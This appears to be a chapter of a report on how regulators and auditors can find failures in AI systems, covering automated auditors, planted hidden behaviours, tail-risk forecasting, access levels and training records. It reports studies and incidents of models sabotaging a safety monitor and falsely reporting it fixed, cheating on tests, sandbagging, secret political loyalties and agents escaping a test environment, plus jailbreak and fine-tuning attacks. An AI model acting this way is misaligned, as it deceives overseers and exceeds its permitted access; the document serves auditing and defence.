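A new example of failure is much easier to find than a new kind of failure. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), researchers generated natural rewordings of 241 exam questions that a Qwen language model had answered correctly. They already knew of six kinds of rewording that could make the model fail, but did not tell the generator to produce them. They then ranked the rewordings with a score based on the model's internal activity, without looking at whether the model answered them correctly. The score helped pick out rewordings that made the model fail, but the search found no new, reusable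 kind.

### Comparing two versions of a model

When a company updates a model, an auditor can use "model diffing" to search for differences between the old and new versions. In its simplest form, another language model reads the two versions' answers and describes how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this simple method worked about as well as one that analyses the models' internal features, and that it usually described the changes in more general terms.

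A model can change even when its answers look the same. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that each version gives to every possible next word or word fragment. Words and fragments that are consistently more probable in the newer version give clues to what the company trained it on, even when the input text is about something else. An auditor can therefore learn something about recent training without seeing the training data, as long as the company reveals the output probabilities.

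An auditor with access to the models' internal activity can compare that too, using a technique called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to models with different designs, which might let a regulator compare competing products as well as successive versions of one. The AI company Anthropic has used model diffing to track how one of its Claude models learned, during training, to recognise tests.

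Comparing two versions of a system can reveal only their differences. If both versions of a sepsis alert rely on antibiotic orders, the comparison will miss that flaw. The auditor also needs the company to have kept the old version. Most changes between versions are harmless or deliberate, so the auditor still has to test whether a given change hurts anyone.

### Automated auditors

A sepsis alert takes a fixed set of measurements as input, but people can ask a chatbot anything, and some language models also act as agents that use software tools. Human testers can test only a tiny part of what chatbots and agents might do, so researchers have begun to use other language models as testers.

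Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher starts it with a "seed", a short instruction describing a situation or behaviour to explore. An auditor model then plans a scenario and plays it out over many turns with the model under test (the target). The auditor writes the user's messages, invents tools for the target and makes up their results. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for qualities such as deception, and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

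In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models, working as agents inside fictional companies, found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic had seen this behaviour before. But when the researchers varied the scenarios, some models also tried to report acts that were explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. The models seemed to be following the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than weighing any harm.

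The seeds limit how open-ended the search can be, because people decide where it starts. Anthropic considered 111 scenarios too few to explore many unusual cases, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, whose *Inspect Petri* now offers over 170. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, has built its own extension, which simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company to make the test harder to recognise, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

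### How well do automated auditors work?

Nobody can count the failures an auditor missed in a real product if nobody knows about them. Researchers therefore plant failures in models and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told about them can find them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models to test this kind of search. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four models, using different training methods, and trained every model not to reveal its planted behaviour. An "investigator agent", itself a language model, then questioned each model. At the end of a session the agent named ten possible hidden behaviours, and the researchers counted the session as a success if any of the ten was right.

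The agent succeeded in 35.5% of sessions with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best extra tool, which generated many varied openings for the target to continue. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

Some tools made the agent worse. One altered a target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool gave the agent summaries of earlier Petri conversations. Agents that read them asked the target far fewer questions, and many used those questions to pursue possible faults Petri had flagged, such as a desire for self-preservation. One planted behaviour was a tone that grew more enthusiastic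 as a conversation went on. Agents mistook it for flattery even though the summaries described it directly.

These success rates overstate how useful the agent would be to a regulator, because it was allowed ten guesses and could succeed even if nine were wrong. A regulator that sent a company ten allegations, at least nine of them false, would soon lose its credibility. But the agent used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

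A smaller experiment at Anthropic included harmless models, so it could test for false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and prepared two others without that training. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

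In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that the problem was fixed. The automated part of the audit produced clear examples like this for all three saboteurs, but only one stood out in its overall report and average scores. The other two had much the same average scores as the harmless models, which also misbehaved sometimes. The human auditor caught these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A regulator that accepts only a company's summary scores could miss evidence that the company's tools have already produced.

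Some of the harmless models' behavior also looked suspicious. One of these models, acting as a monitor, gave a false and misleading report. The auditor looked for more evidence, found no other clear case, and put the chance of sabotage below 50%. The task was easier than a real search because the auditor knew to look for sabotage and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide it.

Researchers sometimes build decoy models to provoke false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which a team had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. One decoy, named Baobab, overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, but always performed as well as it could. A regulator could use such decoys to test an auditing tool for false alarms before relying on it.

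Even when an automated auditor finds a real behaviour, the score it gives may depend more on the set-up than on the model. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks, scoring the cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor model a real software project to draw on, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When they gave it transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a similar test, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only a short summary of the other test produced much of the same rise. Because scores changed this much while the targets stayed the same, a regulator can't read such a score as the rate at which a model cheats in real use.

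### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and drawn at random, a system that fails at a rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing them all. The auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance very small, usually below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

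After 1,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 0.3% of the time. But a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 clean tests.

The bound applies only to the kind of inputs that the auditor sampled. If dialysis patients make up 1% of the test cases, 300,000 tests include about 3,000 of them, and the bound for that group is weaker, at 1 in 1,000. If the sample contains no dialysis patients, there is no bound for them. There is also no bound for situations that arise after the test, such as an epidemic or a new laboratory analyser.

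The tests must also be independent. Small variations of one scenario are likely to succeed or fail together, so 300 scenarios with 1,000 variations each do not count as 300,000 independent tests. The rule also does not apply to cases that an auditor picked because they looked suspicious. Such cases are better for finding failures, but an auditor cannot use a clean run on them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. An auditor who wants to do both needs a targeted search and a separate random sample.

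A failure that nobody knows about can also go unnoticed when it occurs in a test, and a test counts as clean only if a person or program would have noticed a failure. A judge model that checks for deception will pass an answer containing a dangerous medical error, so an auditor can't use 300,000 such passes to set an upper limit on the rate of medical errors.

### Estimating what is still unseen

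The failures an auditor has already found give a clue to how many kinds remain. Suppose the auditor reviews 2,000 randomly chosen cases, sorts the failures into kinds, and finds 14 kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure at about 14/2,000, or 0.7%.

Any of the 2,000 cases could have come last, and it would then have been a surprise only if no other case showed the same kind of failure. Exactly 14 cases meet that condition, so 14 in 2,000 is a sensible estimate of the chance that the next case will show a new kind of failure.

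Tracking the kinds of failure seen only once can help an auditor decide when to stop. If such kinds keep appearing at the same rate, the search is still finding something new. If nearly every failure is a repeat, more of the same sampling will probably add little, and the auditor might do better to try a different source of cases.

The estimate depends on how finely the auditor sorts the failures. An auditor who treats "misses patients on dialysis" and "misses patients with kidney disease" as separate kinds will tend to count more one-offs than one who combines them. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the next new kind of failure will be. Like the rule of three, it applies only to the source the cases came from. If the cases are drivers' complaints, for example, it estimates the chance that the next complaint describes a new kind of failure, not the chance that the next journey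 reveals one.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Language models are harder to test because they can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely style of answer. Over 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests, so a tester who asks each question once will miss most of these failures.

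Asking 10,000 times takes a lot of computing, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the unsafe version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, this method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low for a single request would take about 30,000 answers from the original model, all of them harmless.

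Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request. Rewording it, even innocently, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor also has to consider requests that nobody has tried.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to use a small set of requests to predict the worst result in a much larger set. For each request, the researchers estimate the probability *p* that the model will show a chosen behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. They convert *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), that increases with *p*. The highest score tends to rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it to the size of the large one.

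Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, that share was 72%. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a system look safer than it is.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a regulator may still be able to tell whether a behaviour will probably appear within a day of release or almost never. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, while popular chatbots receive billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, and did not study what happens when users find new uses for a model or attackers change tactics.

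Both methods require the auditor to name the behaviour first, so neither can estimate *p* for a type of failure that nobody knows about. They are useful when the type of failure is known but nobody has yet seen it in this system.

### Turning a finding into a standard

A regulator that finds a failure through open-ended search may have no agreed standard to enforce, so the company can dispute that it is a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica argued that it discriminated against Black defendants, because the rate at which it wrongly labelled people as likely to reoffend differed by race. The developer replied that its scores met a different definition of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. More data could not settle the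 argument because the two sides had different standards.

Safety is often defined even more vaguely. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that many researchers assume people know unsafe behaviour when they see it. That may be enough to start an investigation, but a company needs a more precise definition to comply with an order.

An auditor can search for possible failures first, and the regulator can then set a standard for the ones the search finds. Suppose a search suggests that a hospital's alert misses sepsis in dialysis patients. The regulator can define the group, decide what share of cases the alert must catch, and write down how to measure it. It should then run the test on new patients, because a wide search always flags some groups by mistake. If an auditor checks 200 groups that the alert serves well, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of such groups, about ten will be flagged by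 chance. If the problem shows up again in the new patients, the regulator has a test that it can repeat on the repaired alert and on competing products.

Tools for auditing language models are starting to support both stages. Anthropic has connected Petri, which searches widely, to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Given the results of Slater and colleagues, a regulator that wants a repeatable test would have to specify the auditor model, its instructions and background material, and the judge, as well as the behaviour. Otherwise a company could pass or fail because the set-up changed.

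The regulator can publish the standard and the method but keep some of the test cases secret, to stop companies from fixing only the cases they know about. It also has to keep searching for other failures, because the new test covers only the failure that prompted it.

This reply works better for future conduct than for past conduct, because a company could fairly object to a fine for failing a test that did not exist when it released its product. But some legal duties don't need a detailed test. A general ban on discrimination, or a duty to recall unsafe cars, can cover a failure that nobody had described.

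## How much more can an auditor find with deeper access to the model?

Most third-party evaluators have only black-box access to a model, according to Brundage and colleagues. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes a method for investigating AI incidents, and its standard example of a black-box investigator is a regulator that arrives after the event. Such a regulator needs either the company's cooperation or a legal power to get deeper access. Companies often resist because this could expose trade secrets and personal data. Whether a regulator should insist depends on how many more failures it would find, and researchers have only recently begun to measure that.

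### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. This has proved an unreliable way to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (planted behaviour that only a particular input triggers). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results of black-box (query-only) testing depend on the techniques an evaluator uses to draw out a behaviour. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same model.

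Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access permits:

- Black-box access allows standard test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, and attacks that the auditor has developed on some other model.
- Grey-box access, if it includes output probabilities, lets the auditor see whether a change to the prompt has brought a forbidden answer closer, even when the answer itself hasn't changed.
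- White-box access adds attacks that use the model's gradients, direct changes to its internal activity, interpretability (the study of what that activity represents) and fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.
- Outside-the-box access allows checks on the company's data, methods and code, and helps the auditor design tests that the company has not already run.

A gradient measures how a tiny change to each part of an input would alter the output. An auditor with gradients can calculate which changes push the model towards a failure, instead of trying changes one by one. On language models, this often produces attacks that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to think of. An auditor without gradients can sometimes get the same benefit by developing attacks on an open model and then using them on the closed one. Researchers found several of the most effective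 attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

Fine-tuning can expose abilities that a model has but normally doesn't show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can find out what it would do for someone who stole or altered it.

Interpretability might also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Querying the chatbot can produce examples, but finding none proves little. Showing that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be much stronger evidence. But a capable chatbot's internal activity probably does distinguish them, and the auditor would then have to find out whether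 this affects the answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

Their paper is a survey and an argument. It doesn't compare auditors who had different access to the same model.

An auditor may not need a copy of the model to use these techniques. The company can keep the weights on its own computers and run the auditor's programs there, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Such labels can mislead because papers use them differently. *Expanding External Access* counts some fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A regulator would do better to name the techniques it wants to use than to ask for "grey-box" or "white-box" access.

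### The case for starting with queries

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, mainly because the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the design, the settings and the random numbers at the start of training. An auditor therefore can't tell from the data alone whether the finished model is biased. The same applies to the training procedure and to the model's design without its weights. Only tests of the trained model give direct evidence about the system people will use.

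Black-box tests are also cheaper than the alternatives and need less technical skill, so a regulator can repeat them often. The same test still works after a company redesigns its model, and on competitors' products. An auditor can also test situations that have not yet arisen and so don't appear in records of past use.

Queries also reveal less about a company's technology than its code or weights would. But Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest in *Auditing AI* that capping the number of queries might be appropriate, because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

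Black-box results may not match how the system behaves in practice, because a company could connect the auditor to a different model, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Cen and Alur go too far when they describe the match as guaranteed. Their own list of unsolved problems includes manipulation.

They also accept that queries cannot reveal what developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or why a system made a particular decision. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the feed's objective earlier might have asked the company to justify that weighting.

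Cen and Alur decide how much further access an auditor needs by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, so that the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For example, if a hiring tool has to select men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other, *g*(*f*) is the absolute difference between the two rates minus 0.05.

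If the law presumes that the tool complies, the auditor needs enough evidence to reject *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, and the company has an incentive to disclose as little as possible. If the law presumes that the tool does not comply, the company has to supply the evidence and benefits from sharing its files. Either way, the auditor can work out whether queries could ever produce enough evidence to overturn the presumption, and ask for more access if not.

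This would help a regulator justify a request for access, but only after somebody has written down *g*, which isn't possible for a failure that nobody has described.

The two papers are compatible, because queries can be both necessary and insufficient. They differ mainly over routine audits. Cen and Alur think access to the whole pipeline is often unnecessary, because a procedure that has to work on many systems can't be tailored to the internals of each one.

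Auditors sometimes can't even query the model they are investigating. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

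### Searching for a planted secret

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" to test whether people could find a failure without being told what it was. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to measure. Four teams then investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the objective.

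Goyal and colleagues contrast a team that had only black-box access and failed to find a model's objective with a team that found it using the model's weights and training data. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, can recover such objectives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its objective never revealed it under realistic conditions.

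The game is evidence that deeper access helps auditors, but it involved one model and only one team without that access. The teams with deeper access received both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

A broader comparison, using the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, is much less favourable to white-box access. Their AI investigator received one extra tool at a time. On the easiest group of models, its success rate averaged 46.9% across the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, white-box tools reduced its success rate by nearly four percentage points. The three best tools overall were black-box.

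One group of models had a planted scepticism about AI regulation. In one of these models, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the black-box tool that worked best overall.

White-box tools sometimes provided a good clue that the investigator failed to use. For example, some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A skilled person might have used the clue better.

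The successful black-box tools also needed more than an ordinary chat window. One wrote the first words of the model's reply, and another made the model write the user's next message. The second tool exposed models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, because those models tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped detect that behaviour. A regulator that accepts only black-box access should therefore ask for control over the prompt format.

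Queries are much worse at finding a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views proposed an extreme act, such as sabotage, that would help this politician, the model encouraged it in about 70% of test conversations. It did the same for other politicians at most once in 100 conversations, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

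The researchers then varied what the auditor knew. Five ways of questioning the model failed when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and also when the auditor knew what sort of conversation would trigger the loyalty but not whom it favoured. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, no method succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. Petri, the automated auditor, could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it had both the name and the trigger.

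An auditor could in principle try every politician with every trigger, but that would take 200,000 conversations for 200 politicians and 50 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair.

Screening the training data found some of the poisoned examples. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, so their experiment shows that queries can fail but does not show that access to the weights would have succeeded.

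### Trading access for queries and computing power

A regulator that can't get deeper access might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying access, queries and computing power together. For each audit task, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that uses whatever the auditor can see to predict what the auditor wants to know.

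- *Access* began with the model's final answer. The researchers then added the raw score or the probabilities behind that answer, followed by the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. They added the layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
- *Data* was the number of queries, or of recorded conversations, available to the auditor.
- *Compute* was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

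The researchers trained probes for every combination of access and number of queries, repeating each one 64 times with different random choices. They then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. An auditor can substitute queries for access, or access for queries, where a curve connects high access and few queries with low access and many queries. If adding queries never reaches a better curve, no number of them will make up for the missing access. A better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what an auditor could do.

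#### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, regardless of which is higher. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models on artificial data and deliberately made some fairer than others. The probe estimated each model's gap using 4 to 100 queries.

With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

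Basic sampling theory helps explain why the number of queries matters so much. Suppose an auditor divides *n* queries equally between two groups, and the model returns yes about half the time in each. The variance of each group's average is 0.25/(*n*/2), and the variance of the difference between the averages is twice that, or 1/*n*. The typical error in the difference is therefore 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. The auditor needs only the outputs to estimate this difference, so more queries can replace access to the model's internals.

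#### Detecting manipulated answers

In the manipulation task, a dishonest company receives a query, runs its model on a different input and reports that answer. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models. They chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's decision, kept its confidence about the same and otherwise resembled the original query as closely as possible.

On the scale used in the sepsis studies, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. To do better, it would have had to learn the company's model itself.

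On average across all query budgets and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of the substitution that later layers lose. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to some of the model's internals.

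Those gains raise the average only to about 0.7, which is far from reliable detection. Cheating is much easier to catch when the cheater chooses substitutes without matching the model's confidence. In the researchers' tests, such substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, so the raw score alone gave almost perfect detection.

The task also assumes that the company truthfully reports the internal activity for the substituted input. A company that fakes answers might fake this too, although making several layers look consistent is harder than changing a yes to a no.

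#### Detecting lies

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They instructed each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked it whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is a city. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average scores across the four models, using the largest probe, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

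| What the auditor sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the last hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, giving the auditor thirty times as many conversations did not quite make up for denying it access to one layer. But the auditor gained little from going deeper into the model, since each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

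The number of extra conversations needed to make up for shallower access differed between models. For Mistral's model, 3,000 conversations without access to hidden layers gave a better score (0.88) than 100 conversations with access to one (0.85). With 3,000 conversations and only the text of the replies, a small probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. A regulator that used Gemma to decide how much access auditors need could ask for too little from other companies.

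### When queries can replace access

More queries make a measurement more precise. They are a good substitute for deeper access when the failure is in the outputs themselves, such as unequal approval rates, but they can't help when honest and dishonest behaviour produce outputs that look the same, as with the yes-or-no answers in the manipulation task.

An auditor who can only query the model could find a failure with a rare trigger by happening to ask the right question. But if one in a million queries triggers the failure, the rule of three implies that the auditor would need about three million random queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Access to the training data or the weights might make the search faster. Otherwise, a regulator's best hope may be a tip from a user about where to look.

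Computing power was the weakest substitute in two of the three tasks. It mattered for fairness because the probe had to combine many answers into one estimate. However, these results concern only the size of the probe. An auditor can also use computing power to generate more and better queries, which helped the investigator in the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues.

### When the failure is new

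In the lie-detection experiment, Goyal and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one kind of failure would detect a related kind. They applied their probes, without retraining, to three other types of lie. In the first, a user with harmful intentions asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says that it doesn't. In the second, the model deliberately picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. In the third, it describes its own character falsely.

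With full access and 3,000 conversations, the probes scored an average of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. Deeper access sometimes lowered the score. On deliberately wrong answers from Meta's Llama, the probe scored 0.57 when given word probabilities and 0.49, about the same as guessing, when given all the layers. Once the probe could use hidden layers, more training conversations also tended to lower scores slightly on new types of lie.

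Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of being instructed to lie, and those effects are missing when a model lies for another reason. More detailed information made it easier to fit the known failure too closely. A regulator with a detector that is very accurate on a past failure could therefore wrongly trust it to catch a new one.

In all three tasks, the auditor knows what to look for, and every probe needs labelled examples. The fairness probe, for instance, trained on 1,155 models whose gaps the researchers had already measured. An auditor can't get such examples for a failure that nobody has described. Two of the tasks also used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, and none tested the value of a company's training data or documents. The results can help a regulator decide what access it needs to investigate a known concern,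 but they don't show how much it would need for an open-ended search.

The auditing game and the 56 planted models come closer to an open-ended search because the investigators did not know which behaviour to look for. They did know that there was one to find, which a regulator usually does not. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones, since brief extra training tends to change a small, fairly recognisable part of a model's activity. For now, the case for white-box access in open-ended searches rests mainly on one game and on the limits of the alternatives.

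### Which access for which failure

The table below lists the least access likely to reveal each kind of failure. "Experiment" means researchers measured whether the method worked, often on small or specially built models. "Argument" means the entry is based on reasoning about the technique or on related research.

| Kind of failure | Least access likely to reveal it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal results for groups the auditor can name | Black-box, with enough queries | Experiment: Goyal and colleagues |
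| Poor results for a group nobody has named | Black-box, plus correct answers for many cases | Experiment: Eyuboglu and colleagues, whose method missed most groups |
| A hidden habit that shows in many conversations | Black-box, with control over the prompt format | Experiment: Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Careless substitution of answers | Grey-box, with raw scores | Experiment: Goyal and colleagues |
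| Careful substitution of answers | Hidden layers, including the first | Experiment: Goyal and colleagues, with modest success |
| A kind of lie the auditor has examples of | Grey-box, with one hidden layer | Experiment: Goyal and colleagues |
| A new kind of lie | No level has worked reliably | Experiment: Goyal and colleagues |
| A secret loyalty with a rare trigger | Training data | Experiment: Lamerton and Roger, who did not test white-box methods |
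| Harmful answers too rare for ordinary sampling | White-box | Experiment: Angell and colleagues, for known types of harm |
| A dangerous ability that training has suppressed | Fine-tuning | Argument: Casper and colleagues |
| Weakness to attacks that look like gibberish | White-box, or a similar open model | Argument: Casper and colleagues, from published attacks |
| A careless choice of training objective | Outside-the-box, with development records | Argument: Cen and Alur |

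## What do training data, logs and development records reveal that testing cannot?

Suppose a former patient asks the hospital to remove her records from its sepsis alert, and the hospital says it has. An auditor who can only query the alert has to infer from its scores whether the model trained on her data. Models often behave a little differently on examples they trained on, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that tests based on this difference give many false positives.

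An auditor can check the deletion of a patient's records much more easily by reading the code than by testing the model. In SISA, a published design for deleting data, the owner divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. To delete the patient's records, the owner retrains only the model that used them. The auditor then has to check that the retraining leaves her records out.

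Training records can also help auditors check privacy guarantees. Some training methods add random noise to limit what the finished model can reveal about any one person, and the software keeps a running total of the privacy allowance used. An auditor can read that total in the training record, whereas estimating it from the finished model takes a lot of computing.

In both cases the auditor also needs evidence that the owner ran the code it handed over. Investigators of ordinary computer incidents rely on logs for this, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that "a model should never be separated from its logs".

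### What a useful record contains

Records can help check claims the owner has already made, such as those about deletion and privacy. They can also expose failures that nobody has described, because they document choices that the model's outputs don't reveal. The table lists what an owner might keep at each stage, based on the kinds of evidence discussed in the survey and in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*.

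| Stage | What to keep | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sources, dates, and which people each source covers | Whose records are missing? |
| Cleaning | The code that changed or removed data, and the rule for labels | Does "septic" in the data mean what a doctor means by it? |
| Training | Data version, settings, random numbers, order of the examples, saved copies of the model along the way | Which choices produced this model, and when did a behaviour first appear? |
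| Testing | Test cases, method of counting, and all results, including unpublished ones | What had the owner already seen go wrong? |
| Serving | Model version, input, output, settings, and what staff did next | What happened in this case, and did anyone act on it? |
| Retirement | Which sites still run which version, and a copy of the old model | Who is still exposed to a known fault? |

Such records would contain traces of several of the hospital's failures. An auditor who counted patients by ward and year would see that one ward has almost none before last spring, even without knowing about its paper charts. But the auditor still has to notice this gap and ask whether it matters.

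### Why complete logs are hard to keep

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems are harder to log than ordinary software, partly because there are far more possible paths to record. What happens in a pipeline depends on the data, outside events and random numbers. It can also depend on the order of the training examples. Researchers have shown that someone can damage a model by manipulating this order without changing any of the data. An auditor who has the data and the code but not the order could therefore miss the cause of a failure.

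Each stage also needs a different kind of record. A training log has to track how millions or billions of weights change, while a serving log has to connect each output with the person or program that sent the input. Because storage is limited and logging slows a system down, the owner has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which failure an investigator will look for.

Logs can also be confidential. The hospital's serving log contains patients' measurements, so the hospital would have to remove identifying details before an outsider could read it. This is difficult when new entries arrive all the time, and it can remove evidence. For example, if the hospital deletes ward names to protect patients, the auditor can no longer see that one ward is missing.

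### Checking that a training run happened

A dishonest owner could hand over a training log that describes a different model. Proof-of-learning is one proposed safeguard, though the survey describes it mainly as a way to settle who owns a model. During training, the owner saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data. A trusted third party can later restart training from one saved copy and check that the result is close to the next copy. It can't expect an exact match, because repeating the same training on different hardware gives slightly different weights.

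That tolerance turned out to be a weakness. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that a cheat could forge a proof with less computation than honest training requires. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), written mostly by designers of the original scheme, described forgeries that needed even less computation and worked under a range of verification settings. It concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works. A regulator can still ask for the saved copies but would be wise to compare them with other records, such as computing bills and messages between staff.

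### One incident, three investigators

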